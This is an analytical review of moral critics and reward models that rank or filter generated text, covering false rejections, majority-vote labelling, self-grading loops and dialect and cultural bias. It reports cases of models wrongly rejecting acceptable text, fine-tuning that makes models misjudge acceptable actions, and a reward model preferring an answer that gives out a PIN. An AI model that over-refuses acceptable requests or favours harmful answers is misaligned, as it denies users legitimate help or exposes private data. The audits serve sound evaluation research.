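To generate moral actions, Emelin and colleagues gave a language model the norm, situation and intention and sampled ten actions. The critic received the same three sentences and scored each action by its probability of being moral, and the system returned the highest-scoring action. They did the same for immoral actions, with the scores reversed. Three workers then rated the result for each of a fixed set of 200 test cases.

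| Method | Fits the norm (all) | Moral requests | Immoral requests | Achieves the intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| One draft, written with the consequence known | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Best of ten | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Second draft guided by a predicted consequence | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Ranking raised the norm rating by 0.17 without lowering the intention rating. A critic that selects for obedience to a norm could have lowered the intention rating by favouring actions that obey the norm but achieve nothing.

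The method in the last row first picks the best of ten actions, as before. It then generates ten possible consequences of that action and picks the most plausible. Finally, it generates ten new actions using that consequence, and a critic that is also given the consequence picks the best one.

Emelin and colleagues attribute the extra 0.06 to predicting consequences. That may be right, but providing a human-written consequence added only 0.03 when there was no ranking. The three-step method also samples twenty actions instead of ten. A comparison with plain best-of-twenty would have separated the effect of predicting consequences from that of having more candidates.

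### The nine actions nobody rated

Ranking fails in one of the published examples. The norm is that people should keep their pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his energetic border collie. Without ranking, the generator has him take her on long walks with no leash. With ranking, the selected output is a short daily walk, which still has no leash and would hardly tire a border collie. Only the second draft, in which James buys a leash and takes the dog on a long walk, follows the norm and achieves his goal.

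The short walk has two possible explanations. Perhaps none of the ten candidates mentioned a leash, in which case no critic could have helped. Or perhaps one did and the critic ranked it too low, which would be a false rejection. The norm in the dataset misspells "leash" as "leech", and in one of the unranked drafts James puts his dog on a leech, so the generator may have misinterpreted the norm. But the paper doesn't list the other nine candidates, so this is a guess.

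The same uncertainty affects the main result, as two hypothetical cases show when the ratings are treated as shares of suitable actions. In the first, every draft has a 66% chance of being suitable, whatever the story. Ten drafts would then almost always include a suitable one, and nearly all of the 17% of failures after ranking would be false rejections. In the second, the generator never finds a suitable action for 17% of the stories and finds one 80% of the time for the rest. The average before ranking is still 66%, but even a critic that makes no mistakes reaches only 83%.

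The published ratings fit both cases equally well. Nobody rated the nine rejected candidates, so the experiment did not measure false rejections. Measuring them would have required rating 1,800 more actions for the best-of-ten row.

### Reward models on the same stories

The critic in that experiment was trained on Moral Stories. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models that developers use for general chatbot training. They gave each model the situation and intention but not the norm, and checked whether it scored the moral path higher than the immoral one. This amounts to best-of-two with candidates written by people.

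The five most closely studied models preferred the morally acceptable path to the unacceptable one in 88.0% to 95.1% of pairs and ranked it lower in the remaining 5% to 12%. A model's general quality did not reliably predict its accuracy on this task. Eurus-RM-7B scored lowest of the five on RewardBench, the standard test for reward models, but highest on Moral Stories.

These accuracies probably overstate how well the models judge actions. Each path included its consequence as well as its action, and Emelin and colleagues had already found that the mood of the consequence is nearly enough to identify the right answer. A reward model could therefore do well by preferring happy endings. Repeating the test with the actions alone would show whether the models relied on this.

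The same five models were right only 70% to 75% of the time on ETHICS, a benchmark that covers five areas of ethics. They did well on justice, duties and virtues but were close to chance on the other two. These required choosing the more pleasant of two situations, a task labelled utilitarianism, and choosing which of two actions is acceptable by common sense. Ghazaryan and Dönmez traced much of the failure to how they had posed the questions.

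| Part of ETHICS | Accuracy with a fixed, general prompt | Accuracy when the prompt says what to look for |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant situation | 0.417–0.585 | 0.693–0.787 |
| Acceptable action, matched pairs | 0.394–0.893 | 0.959–0.996 |

The largest model, INF-ORM-70B, ranked the acceptable action above the unacceptable one in 39.4% of the matched pairs with one prompt and 99.6% with the other. A critic's error rate on moral text therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a published rate could be badly wrong for a different prompt.

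### Reranking fiction for its morals

Fiction is a harder case, because a story may be dull if every character behaves well. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used a moral critic to choose what happens next in a story. The critic, Delphi, is an 11-billion-parameter language model that they trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, some from Moral Stories. Delphi predicts how people would judge an action from a description such as "helping a friend spread fake news".

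The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence everyday stories. The model generated several continuations, and Delphi picked the most morally positive. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), explains that each continuation's score was the probability of a positive judgment minus the probability of a negative one. When several scored above 0.999, the team chose one of them at random, which kept a little of the variety that always taking the top score would lose.

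Three people rated each of 100 stories. They judged the moral content in terms of care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, and said whether the characters were better or worse off at the end. Stories written with Delphi scored 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the strongest baselines. One baseline reranked the candidates with a sentiment classifier, so Delphi's advantage was not just from selecting positive sentences.

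Jiang and colleagues report no loss in language quality, but they scored grammar, fluency, flow and interest together, so a story that became smoother and duller could have kept the same score. The moral ratings measured the same quality that Delphi selected for. Readers didn't compare the chosen sentences with the rejected ones, so the experiment can't show how many good plot turns Delphi rejected.

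The selection rule seems likely to lose some good text because of how Delphi classifies it. Delphi has a middle category, "discretionary", for acts that are up to the individual, such as eating apples, an example from Jiang and colleagues. A sentence about such an act should score near zero under the rule and rank below any sentence about a kind deed. This isn't a false rejection by the strict definition, because both sentences are acceptable. But a rule that prefers the kind deed at every step leaves little room for ordinary acts.

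### A test in which every rejection is a mistake

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on moral statements that it should always accept. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right, so any disagreement from Delphi counts as a false rejection and nobody has to label the statements.

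Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall. It rejected 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, but none for gender and sexual orientation, so its errors were systematic despite the low average.

The wording may explain some of the rejections. "Have the right" can be read as a claim about how the world is, and a person could reasonably doubt that everyone in North Korea has these rights in practice. When the team changed the statements to say that people *should* have the right, rejections fell to 0.2%. Some rejections remained for homeless people and people from North Korea, and this ambiguity can't explain them.

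The method takes little work and could be used far more widely. It needs only a set of statements that everyone involved agrees are acceptable, with one detail that varies. It can't cover cases where people disagree about the statement itself.

### Filtering the circumstances of an act

In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the generated text is a circumstance that changes how people judge an act. Setting a fire is fine at a barbecue and worse in a field of dry grass. The aim was a large collection of such contexts, each with a reason, and a small model that could write more. The process extends West and colleagues' method for everyday knowledge:

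1. GPT-3 wrote 212,000 contexts for 60,000 everyday acts, some making the act more acceptable and some less.
2. A critic scored each context on whether it moved the judgment in the intended direction. The team trained a much smaller student model, Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, on those that passed.
3. The student wrote ten contexts in each direction for new acts. The critic filtered them, a second filter removed those that meant the same thing, and the survivors trained the next student. The team did this twice.
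4. The last of these students wrote contexts for another 94,000 acts. After a stricter filter, the combined collection held 578,000 contexts, on which the team trained a final student.

The critic was DeBERTa-V3-Large, another model used mostly for classification. It was trained on about 20,000 of GPT-3's contexts, each judged by three people.

Rao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 when training their intermediate student models and 0.96 for the released collection. A student model can learn from training data with some errors, but other researchers would use the released contexts directly, so the team wanted high confidence in their quality. People rated 85.9% of a sample of 1,000 as valid.

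The paper includes a rare measurement of false rejection on moral text, though only in an appendix. Rao and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 from the critic's precision-recall curve, where recall was about 0.8, so the critic was rejecting roughly a fifth of the valid contexts. They don't give the recall at a threshold of 0.96, which can't be higher and is probably a good deal lower.

Even the one-fifth figure is probably too low, because the team measured it only on contexts about which all three annotators agreed. This left out the contested contexts, where a critic would probably make most of its mistakes. In a later round of ratings, all three annotators agreed on a context's validity just 57% of the time.

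The critic's reported accuracy is also hard to interpret. On the unanimous test set, its accuracy was 0.86 and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92. Both scores are possible only if about three quarters or more of the test contexts were valid, so a critic that accepted everything would have been right at least that often.

### Training with the critic and without it

Rao and colleagues trained a version of the first student without the critic. Its training set had 143,000 contexts, compared with 85,000 for the filtered version, so the critic had removed about 58,000.

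Between half and three quarters of GPT-3's contexts were valid by the paper's figures, depending on the round of ratings. If the critic rejected a fifth of the valid ones, it discarded about 14,000 to 21,000 valid contexts, or between a quarter and just over a third of everything it removed.

The filtered student was still the better one.

| Measure | Trained with critic | Trained without critic |
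|---|---|---|
| Single best context valid, according to people | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Single best context passes the critic | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Valid contexts in ten samples, according to people | 5.36 | 4.66 |
| Valid and distinct contexts in ten samples | 4.78 | 4.23 |

A student's single best context improved by 8 points by the critic's ratings but only 3 by human ratings, and a 3-point gain could easily be noise. The result for ten samples is stronger, with a gain of about 7 points by human ratings and more distinct contexts. So losing thousands of good examples and training on a much smaller set did no visible harm here. But the measure of distinctness, like West and colleagues' check on variety, only compares texts about the same act, so it could miss the loss of whole kinds of context.

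### When the filter is also the judge

Rao and colleagues used the same critic to choose the training data and to score the results automatically. They also had people rate the results, so readers can see how much the critic's scores differed from the human ratings.

| Who wrote the contexts | Passes the critic | Valid according to people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.03 |
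| First student, trained without critic | 0.60 | 0.51 | +0.09 |
| First student | 0.68 | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| Second student | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| Third student | 0.79 | 0.62 | +0.17 |
| Final student | 0.86 | 0.71 | +0.15 |

The difference between the critic's pass rate and the human rating in a single row proves little, since the pass rate depends on where the team set the threshold. But the threshold was the same in every row, and the critic's pass rate went from 0.03 below the human rating for GPT-3 to 0.15 above it for the final student. The final student beat GPT-3 by 33 points on the critic's scores and by 15 points on human ratings.

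Filtering explains only part of this gap. Even the student trained without the critic scored 9 points higher with the critic than with people, so the critic overrates something about the small model's writing. Filtering widened the gap by another 5 points.

Using one critic both to filter the student's training data and to grade the student's output hides the critic's mistakes. Suppose the critic wrongly favors contexts that mention vulnerable people. Those contexts pass the filter, the student learns to write more of them, and the critic then marks them as correct. The opposite mistake is even harder to find. As with Bhagavatula and colleagues' retrained generator, the student learns to write fewer of the contexts that the critic wrongly rejects. Here the critic also marks the few that remain as wrong, so the student appears to improve as they disappear.

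This affects Rao and colleagues' claim that their 3-billion-parameter student beats GPT-4, 0.86 to 0.77, because only the critic scored that comparison. If the critic underrates GPT-4 as it underrated GPT-3, people would rate GPT-4's contexts at about 0.80, well above the 0.71 they gave the student. The critic may not underrate GPT-4 in the same way, but the published scores can't support the ranking without human ratings of GPT-4.

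*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses one small language model, Gemma-4 4B, as both generator and judge. The model wrote arguments about moral dilemmas, judged them in pairs, and learned from its verdicts through reinforcement learning. A logic solver checked that the duties in each dilemma conflicted, so that the model couldn't earn a reward with an easy compromise. The study concludes that this training can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgment. Agreement between a generator and its judge is weak evidence of quality when both are the same model, and Rao and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't much stronger when one has trained on the other's choices.

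### Critics that explain what is wrong

These critics can only choose among the texts they are given. In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) instead trained a critic to write feedback so that the generator can try again. In their moral task, also based on Moral Stories, the generator receives a situation, an intention and an immoral action. It must write the norm that the action breaks and then a moral alternative.

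To train the critic, the team took correct norms and damaged them automatically. Because they knew what they had changed, they could write matching feedback without asking anyone. The feedback says whether the norm contradicts the story or misses its point, and gives a phrase from the correct norm as a hint. Three people then judged the results for 100 stories.

| Method | Relevant norms | Relevant actions |
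|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 49% | 58% |
| Generator trained on a numerical reward | 52% | 52% |
| Generator with written feedback | 69% | 73% |

This is a large improvement, and the critic was only about a third the size of the generator. But the comparison with numerical rewards is weaker than it looks, because the reward was the BLEU score, and a good norm worded differently from the reference would score badly. A trained moral critic would have been a stronger baseline. The hints also mean that the critic learned to supply part of the answer as well as to find faults.

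The study has no best-of-N comparison for norms, so it doesn't show that feedback beats selection. Emelin and colleagues made a simpler comparison of the two for writing plausible consequences. A single draft scored 0.77. When a critic labelled the draft plausible or implausible and the generator revised it once, the score rose to 0.80. Picking the best of ten drafts gave 0.84. The label didn't identify what was wrong with an implausible draft, and one revision explores much less than ten drafts do.

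False rejections also have different effects when the critic gives feedback. If a selecting critic rejects the blunt note to the dog owner, the note stays in the list, where someone could still find it. If a critic's feedback is that the note is too curt, the generator rewrites it and the blunt version is lost. The rewritten note may be just as good, though, so a mistaken criticism doesn't necessarily leave the user worse off.

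How often bad feedback makes moral text worse is unknown. Paul and colleagues tested bad feedback only on maths problems, by replacing some of a perfect critic's comments with random ones. With a quarter of the comments random, the generator already did worse than with the ordinary trained critic, and with more than half random, the feedback did serious harm, because the generator had learned to follow the critic's feedback. On moral norms, the trained critic produced exactly the expected feedback about 77% of the time, but this figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed faults.

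Ziems and colleagues collected data that could support such a critic for chatbots. For each chatbot reply, three annotators each wrote a rule that applied to it, then wrote a new answer that followed the rule or stayed neutral, so that a moderation system could suggest a better reply instead of only blocking the original. But each annotator worked from their own rule. For the reply about marijuana, someone who cares most about the law and someone who cares most about access to treatment would ask for opposite revisions.

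## Disagreement among people and the moral views critics reject

Suppose a generator writes that it is fine to miss a cousin's wedding because the trip costs too much, and two of five annotators accept this. A developer who needs one label per statement goes with the majority, and the statement becomes a negative example. In the training data it looks the same as a statement that all five annotators rejected.

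### How voting erases a minority view

The chance that a statement gets the label "acceptable" depends on what share of the wider population accepts it and how many annotators vote.

| People who accept it | One annotator | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% | about 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | about 100% |

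Larger panels reduce the effect of careless answers, but with majority voting they also hide minority views. A critic trained on single verdicts can learn to score the wedding statement, a view that two in five people hold, at about 0.40. A critic trained on the majority votes of 101 people learns to score it at 0.02, nearly the same as a view that nobody holds. Both critics reject the statement at a cutoff of 0.5, but a developer using the single-verdict critic could keep it by choosing a lower cutoff.

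Rao and colleagues trained a critic to filter contexts, the circumstances that make an act better or worse, using the majority vote of three annotators for each training label. They set high thresholds for the critic's score. If a critic estimated such labels perfectly, a context would need acceptance from about 71% of people to score 0.8 and about 88% to score 0.96. They also reweighted the invalid examples in training, since these were only about a quarter of the data. If each invalid example counted three times, the two requirements would rise to about 83% and 93%. So even a critic that made no mistakes would exclude from the released collection a context that four in five people accept.

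### What a unanimous test set leaves out

Rao and colleagues tested their critic only on contexts where the annotators all agreed, so its reported accuracy doesn't include its errors on contested ones. An invented example with five annotators and 100 statements shows how much this can matter.

| Annotators who accept | Statements | Majority label | Critic accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | Acceptable | 38 |
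| 4 | 15 | Acceptable | 11 |
| 3 | 10 | Acceptable | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | Unacceptable | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | Unacceptable | 1 |
| 0 | 15 | Unacceptable | 0 |

For the 55 statements on which all five annotators agree, the critic is right 96% of the time and wrongly rejects 5% of the acceptable ones. Across all 100 statements, the same critic's false rejection rate is 17% measured against the majority label, and 25% if a statement counts as acceptable when at least two annotators accept it.

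The 25% is only an average. If the same two people accept all ten statements that received two votes, perhaps because they share a view about family duties, they lose eight of the ten statements that only they would defend.

People often disagree about items in real moral data. All three of Rao and colleagues' raters agreed on only 57% of the generated contexts, and at least two agreed on 82%. At least two of three raters always agree on a yes-or-no question, so these figures must cover finer grades, such as whether a context changes the judgment slightly or significantly. The raters therefore probably agreed fully on whether a context was valid more than 57% of the time.

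In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed people a photograph and an action, such as reading a book, and asked whether the action was wrong, okay or impossible in that scene. Five annotators judged each of about 2,200 situations and explained their answers. Another worker checked each explanation, and the team dropped judgments whose explanations made no sense. Even after this check, the annotators were unanimous on only 42% of the situations. They gave two different answers on 47% and all three on 10%. In at least 322 situations, some annotators called the action wrong and others called it okay.

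Han and colleagues tested the two-answer situations separately and counted a model's answer as right if it matched any annotator's. This avoids penalising a model for giving a minority answer. But a model that always matched the stricter annotators would also get a perfect score, so the score can't show whether a model keeps rejecting the same people's judgments.

### Words and arguments that look like wrongdoing

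A critic can also reject text because it superficially resembles bad text, even when nearly everyone accepts it. For example, a critic might reject "Maria teaches her son that stealing is wrong" because the word "stealing" is common in descriptions of bad behaviour.

For the Moral Stories dataset, Emelin and colleagues told their writers to avoid morally loaded words such as "steal" in the actions. They still found words that appeared mostly in moral actions or mostly in immoral ones. They built a test set of stories whose actions contained none of the 100 most unevenly distributed words, while the training stories contained 2.6 on average. A critic that saw only the action was 5 points less accurate on this test than on the one with unfamiliar norms. The gap shrank to 1 point when the critic also saw the norm, the situation and the intention. The critic apparently relied on these words most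 when it had little other information. Accuracy counts both rejected good actions and accepted bad ones as errors, so these results don't show how many good actions the critic rejected because of these words.

Two other studies do count false alarms, but both test detectors, which assign texts to categories, rather than critics that rank or filter a generator's outputs.

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, asked five language models to find passages in German texts that use a moral value to support a demand. "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering" is such a passage. A history book that mentions duty or guilt usually isn't. On a sample of 150 passages, the models labelled 59% as moralizing, while the three expert annotators averaged 38% and two student assistants 23% to 24%. Becker and colleagues then examined the 729 cases,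 across five models and seven prompts, in which a model saw moralizing and most of the annotators did not. They found three causes:

- The passage used words such as "duty", "responsibility" or "right" descriptively or inside a quotation.
- The excerpt lacked the surrounding text needed to decide.
- The case was borderline, and a reasonable reader could have taken the model's side.

The weaker models more often wrongly flagged passages because of neutral vocabulary, while a larger share of the better models' false alarms were borderline. Of the 12 passages on which the models and the people disagreed most sharply, 10 were borderline. So a stronger detector may leave fewer clear mistakes and more real disagreements. A moralizing passage isn't necessarily bad, and a developer who used such a detector to remove preaching from a chatbot's answers would also lose some plain descriptions of moral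 questions.

The shortcut can be a pattern of argument as well as a word. Citing a talk-show host on climate change is a fallacious appeal to authority, while citing a climatologist is sound. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) had a language model write valid counterparts of this kind for eight types of fallacy, then ran them through a classifier trained on a standard collection of news comments. The classifier flagged 16.6% of the collection's own valid arguments as fallacious, but 58.9% of the new ones. Three annotators checked a sample and confirmed 53 of the new arguments from that collection as valid. The classifier had flagged 30 of these (56.6%).

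To find out why, Singh and colleagues wrote a second set of arguments on the same topics using a different pattern of reasoning. The classifier labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matches the new pattern and 0.4% with the original fallacy. It had learned to recognise the pattern without judging whether the argument used it properly. The standard test had not revealed this because, like tests built on unanimous moral labels, it contained few hard acceptable cases. Two annotators found only 3 sound arguments that resemble fallacies among 183 valid items from four benchmarks.

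The exact rate shouldn't carry over to other settings, since a model wrote the arguments. The classifier flagged 7 of 13 such arguments written by people. General-purpose language models also confused patterns with fallacies, though less strongly. When Singh and colleagues asked them only whether an argument was fallacious, without naming a type, the models flagged the new arguments less often than those already in the collection.

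Some evidence suggests a similar confusion inside language models. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for patterns of internal activity, called features, that distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of the features they found responded much more to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt than to what the prompt was about. The parts of the models that produced moral verdicts also produced verdicts on manners and prudence. A critic built on such a model might therefore mark down a blunt note to a neighbour as if rudeness were a moral fault, but Liga and colleagues did not test critics.

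### Facts the critic was not given

Rao and colleagues give the example of "setting a fire", which is acceptable at a barbecue but not in a field of dry grass, so no single moral score fits both. A critic that is given only those three words has to average over the situations its annotators imagined. If 30% of them pictured a campfire and the rest pictured arson, it will learn a score of about 0.3 and reject the phrase even when the previous line of the story puts everyone around a campfire.

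Missing facts also cause some of the disagreement in the labels. Two annotators with the same values will give opposite verdicts if one imagines a barbecue and the other imagines a burning house. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a comparison of human and model judgments, tried to limit this by telling annotators to assume ordinary circumstances and not to add hypothetical facts.

Han and colleagues measured the effect of context by asking GPT-4 to judge the action alone, then with another model's description of the photograph. The table shows its accuracy on the unanimous situations.

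| GPT-4 was given | Wrong actions | Okay actions | Impossible actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 30.5% | 97.4% | 1.8% | 43.2% |
| Action and scene | 61.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% | 74.7% |

Context greatly improved the average, but GPT-4 went from accepting nearly every okay action to misjudging about a quarter of them as wrong or impossible. Without context, it had mostly judged actions okay by default, which is a safe guess for something like reading a book. Adding context can therefore increase false rejections when a model starts out lenient.

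The quality of the description doesn't fully explain this. When Han and colleagues gave ChatGPT the accurate original descriptions instead of machine-written ones, its accuracy on okay actions fell from 67.7% to 59.7%. But they had built the dataset from situations that ChatGPT had already labeled wrong, so the okay actions in it are largely ones where people disagreed with ChatGPT's label. The test therefore makes ChatGPT look stricter than it would be on ordinary text.

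Han and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 90,000 actions with verdicts, all written by ChatGPT. Average accuracy rose for all five models, but accuracy on okay actions fell for four. For Vicuna-13B, which read descriptions of the scenes, it fell from 99.1% to 64.0%.

### Whose norms the labels record

Emelin and colleagues describe the contributors to Moral Stories in unusual detail. Of the 130 contributors, 98.5% lived in the United States, 76.9% were White, and just over half had a bachelor's or graduate degree. The norms they wrote about came from an earlier collection, Social Chemistry 101, whose contributors were 94% US residents and 89% White. Emelin and colleagues left out norms marked as controversial, so a critic trained on these stories has no direct examples of contested norms and must extrapolate when a generator writes about one.

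Rao and colleagues took their actions from the same collection and acknowledge that their data is probably biased towards Western views. They asked their final student model for a context that makes "not having freedom of speech" in a given country less acceptable. The model answered "in a workplace setting" for Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It gave other answers for China, India, Thailand, Korea and Russia, and the team thought the differences might imply different levels of concern about human rights.

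Showing that a critic rejects the values of people other than its annotators requires comparing its scores with those people's views, because the annotators' backgrounds alone aren't enough evidence. Elle (2025) made this comparison for seven reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*, using opinion surveys that cover 60 demographic groups, mostly defined within the United States. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with how each group had answered.

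How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, varied much less between models. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models matched people from the American South with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst. Elle found no evidence that instructing a model to take a group's perspective corrected this.

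The ranking could also arise because a reward model scores all the answers about equally. This produces nearly even percentages, which resemble the answers of any divided group. Such a group could therefore rank high even if its most common opinion didn't get the top score. Best-of-N keeps only the top-scoring answer, so the study shows a consistent tilt but not how many of a group's answers would be rejected.

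In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how reward models select responses. They wrote social situations from 19 cultures, implying the relevant custom in each without stating it, and had language models write several responses to each situation for the reward models to choose from. They trained their own critic, CRISP-RM, on culture-specific preferences and compared it with seven general-purpose reward models. NormCompass is their test, scored from 1 to 5, and CultureForest is a separate benchmark with its own scale.

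| Who chooses the response | NormCompass, N = 8 | NormCompass, N = 16 | CultureForest, N = 8 | CultureForest, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 3.60 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Seven general reward models | 3.61–3.82 | 3.60–3.83 | 55.3–56.7 | 54.5–56.2 |
| CRISP-RM, 4 billion parameters | 3.89 | 3.92 | 59.5 | 60.2 |

On CultureForest, every general reward model did worse than random choice, and worse with 16 candidates than with 8. The responses these models rejected were therefore more appropriate, on average, than the ones they chose, although the differences were small. This did not happen on NormCompass, so the failure depends on the test.

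CRISP-RM's lead on NormCompass is weaker evidence, because the same kind of automatic evaluator graded the test and produced the critic's training labels. CultureForest is a more independent test, and the critic gained about 3 points over random choice on it. But CultureForest's preference labels come from a language model guided by one reference norm per situation, not from members of the 19 cultures. A single norm can't represent people within a culture who disagree with it.

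The language of a prompt can also affect the scores. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models scored inconsistently across languages. One built on a Chinese company's model was most consistent with Chinese prompts, and two built on American companies' models leaned towards English. The study suggests that the models' original training text is the cause.

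### The dispute over Delphi

Some of these rejections are errors by any standard, such as rejecting a sentence because it contains the word "duty". When a view is contested, people disagree about whether rejecting it is an error. Some think a moral critic should keep what most people accept, while others think it should preserve reasonable disagreement.

Much of this argument has been about Delphi, the critic that Jiang and colleagues used to choose moral continuations for stories. Delphi's judgments matched the labels for 92.8% of unseen examples from its own collection of crowd judgments, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

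*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the Delphi paper, objects to that standard, arguing that averaging individual moral judgments leads to contradictions and that Delphi can only approximate the judgments of the population it was trained on. It adds that some entries in the collection aren't moral judgments. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir, 2022) relays a related criticism, that an average of moral judgments often reflects the majority or the status quo and is "not inherently correct".

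Jiang and colleagues partly answer this by describing Delphi as a model that predicts people's judgments of everyday situations, and as a first step towards a fuller system of machine ethics. On that reading, Delphi's task is to approximate a population's judgments, and its predictions can be accurate even if those judgments are wrong. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of Delphi's answers on US political issues, reports that critics were not persuaded and considered Delphi more normative than descriptive.

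The criticism of Delphi is stronger when the model is used to select text than when it only predicts what people would accept. "Forty per cent of people would accept this" describes a population accurately. But a developer who applies a cutoff of 0.5 removes the sentence, and readers see only what the majority approves of. Even a developer who accepts Jiang and colleagues' defence of the prediction needs a separate reason for the cutoff.

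Some developers do have such a reason. Rao and colleagues used a strict threshold for a collection that other researchers would reuse, and they warn against treating it as moral advice. A widely accepted answer is also less likely to offend when a product gives the same answer to millions of people. Majority labels can be useful without any claim to moral truth, and *Agreement Is Not Alignment* treats them only as a practical point of comparison.

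The argument for pluralism is that a vote can't distinguish a mistaken minority from a reasonable one. Han and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide valid minority views, and they recommend modelling disagreement explicitly. Sorensen and colleagues (2023) took up the pluralist aim in *Value Kaleidoscope*, a paper on values, rights and duties. Rao and colleagues say its model, Kaleido, was built to capture the importance of plural human values in moral decisions. Several people who worked on Delphi, including Jiang, also worked on Kaleido, so the two aims don't belong to opposing groups of researchers.

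### Critics that learn more than one view

One way to preserve disagreement is to model each annotator. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) adds a layer to BERT, a language model often used for classification, that learns how each annotator labels moral content. The layer was able to learn the disagreements, which suggests that they weren't just noise. Predictable disagreements aren't necessarily reasonable, though, since an annotator who accepts everything is also easy to predict. The model did poorly at predicting a single consensus label, partly because few annotators had labelled the same texts. The researchers had no information on the annotators' politics or backgrounds, so they couldn't say whose views the layer had learned.

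*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds a separate reward model for each person from a conversation about their values. On the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, these models predicted participants' choices 65% of the time, compared with 53% for a baseline. Only nine people took part, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. The conversations averaged 18 minutes, which is practical for a personal assistant but not for filtering a large collection on behalf of strangers.

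*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward functions whose votes split in the same proportions as the annotators' votes, and it doesn't require knowing who the annotators are. If 40% of annotators prefer the blunt note to the warm one, about 40% of the functions, by weight, should prefer it too. Averaging the functions' scores would hide the disagreement again, so the developer still has to decide how many votes an output needs.

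Requiring fewer votes to keep an output saves more contested outputs, but it also lets through more bad ones. Suppose five annotators judge each output independently. A contested output that 40% of people accept gets at least three votes 32% of the time and at least two votes 66% of the time, so lowering the requirement from three votes to two about doubles its chance of being kept. An output that everyone would reject on reflection, but that each annotator accepts by mistake 10% of the time, gets at least three votes 0.9% of the time and at least two votes 8% of the time, so its chance of being kept rises about tenfold.

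The three-vote rule is usually better for an assistant that sends one answer, because the ratio of recall to false acceptances matters most there and the looser rule makes it much worse. For a collection meant to represent how people think, losing two thirds of the contested views may be the more serious error. A developer can reduce this conflict by asking the annotators in the minority to judge the same output again a week later, which will remove most careless acceptances and should keep the sincere ones.

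## Audits of reward models and safety filters

When people disagree about a moral view, it's hard to say whether a critic was wrong to reject it. Auditors can avoid this problem with a matched-pair test, in which they take one answer, change a property that shouldn't affect its quality, and check whether the critic's score changes.

An auditor might write the note to the dog owner twice, making the same request once in a paragraph and once in a bulleted list. If the critic scores the list 0.3 higher, the format must have caused the difference. Comparing all the paragraphs in a collection with all the lists would be less informative, because the lists might come from a better generator or answer easier questions.

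A change in score doesn't always cause a false rejection. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 to the score of a threatening note because it is written as a list. A paragraph whose quality puts it 0.5 ahead of the note before the bonus still ranks higher, but one that is only 0.2 ahead ranks below it.

### The same answers in two dialects

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used matched pairs to test reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They started with RewardBench, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming questions and assumed the remaining 1,843 examples were in mainstream English.

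They then rewrote every prompt and answer using two sets of ten rules. One set changes the grammar, so "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The other changes the spelling to reflect pronunciation. They had 17 reward models score both versions.

All 17 models ranked the better answer first less often in AAL than in the original text. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points, averaged 4, and was statistically significant for 12 models. On average, the models ranked the better answer below the worse one about 22% of the time in the original text and about 26% of the time in AAL.

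One reversed verdict involved the question "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?", which is the same in both versions. In mainstream English, a reward model preferred an answer that offered emotional support and suggested consulting a vet, but in African American Language (AAL) it preferred a refusal to help. On the iPhone question, a different model switched from preferring a refusal to preferring an answer that gave the PIN as "1234".

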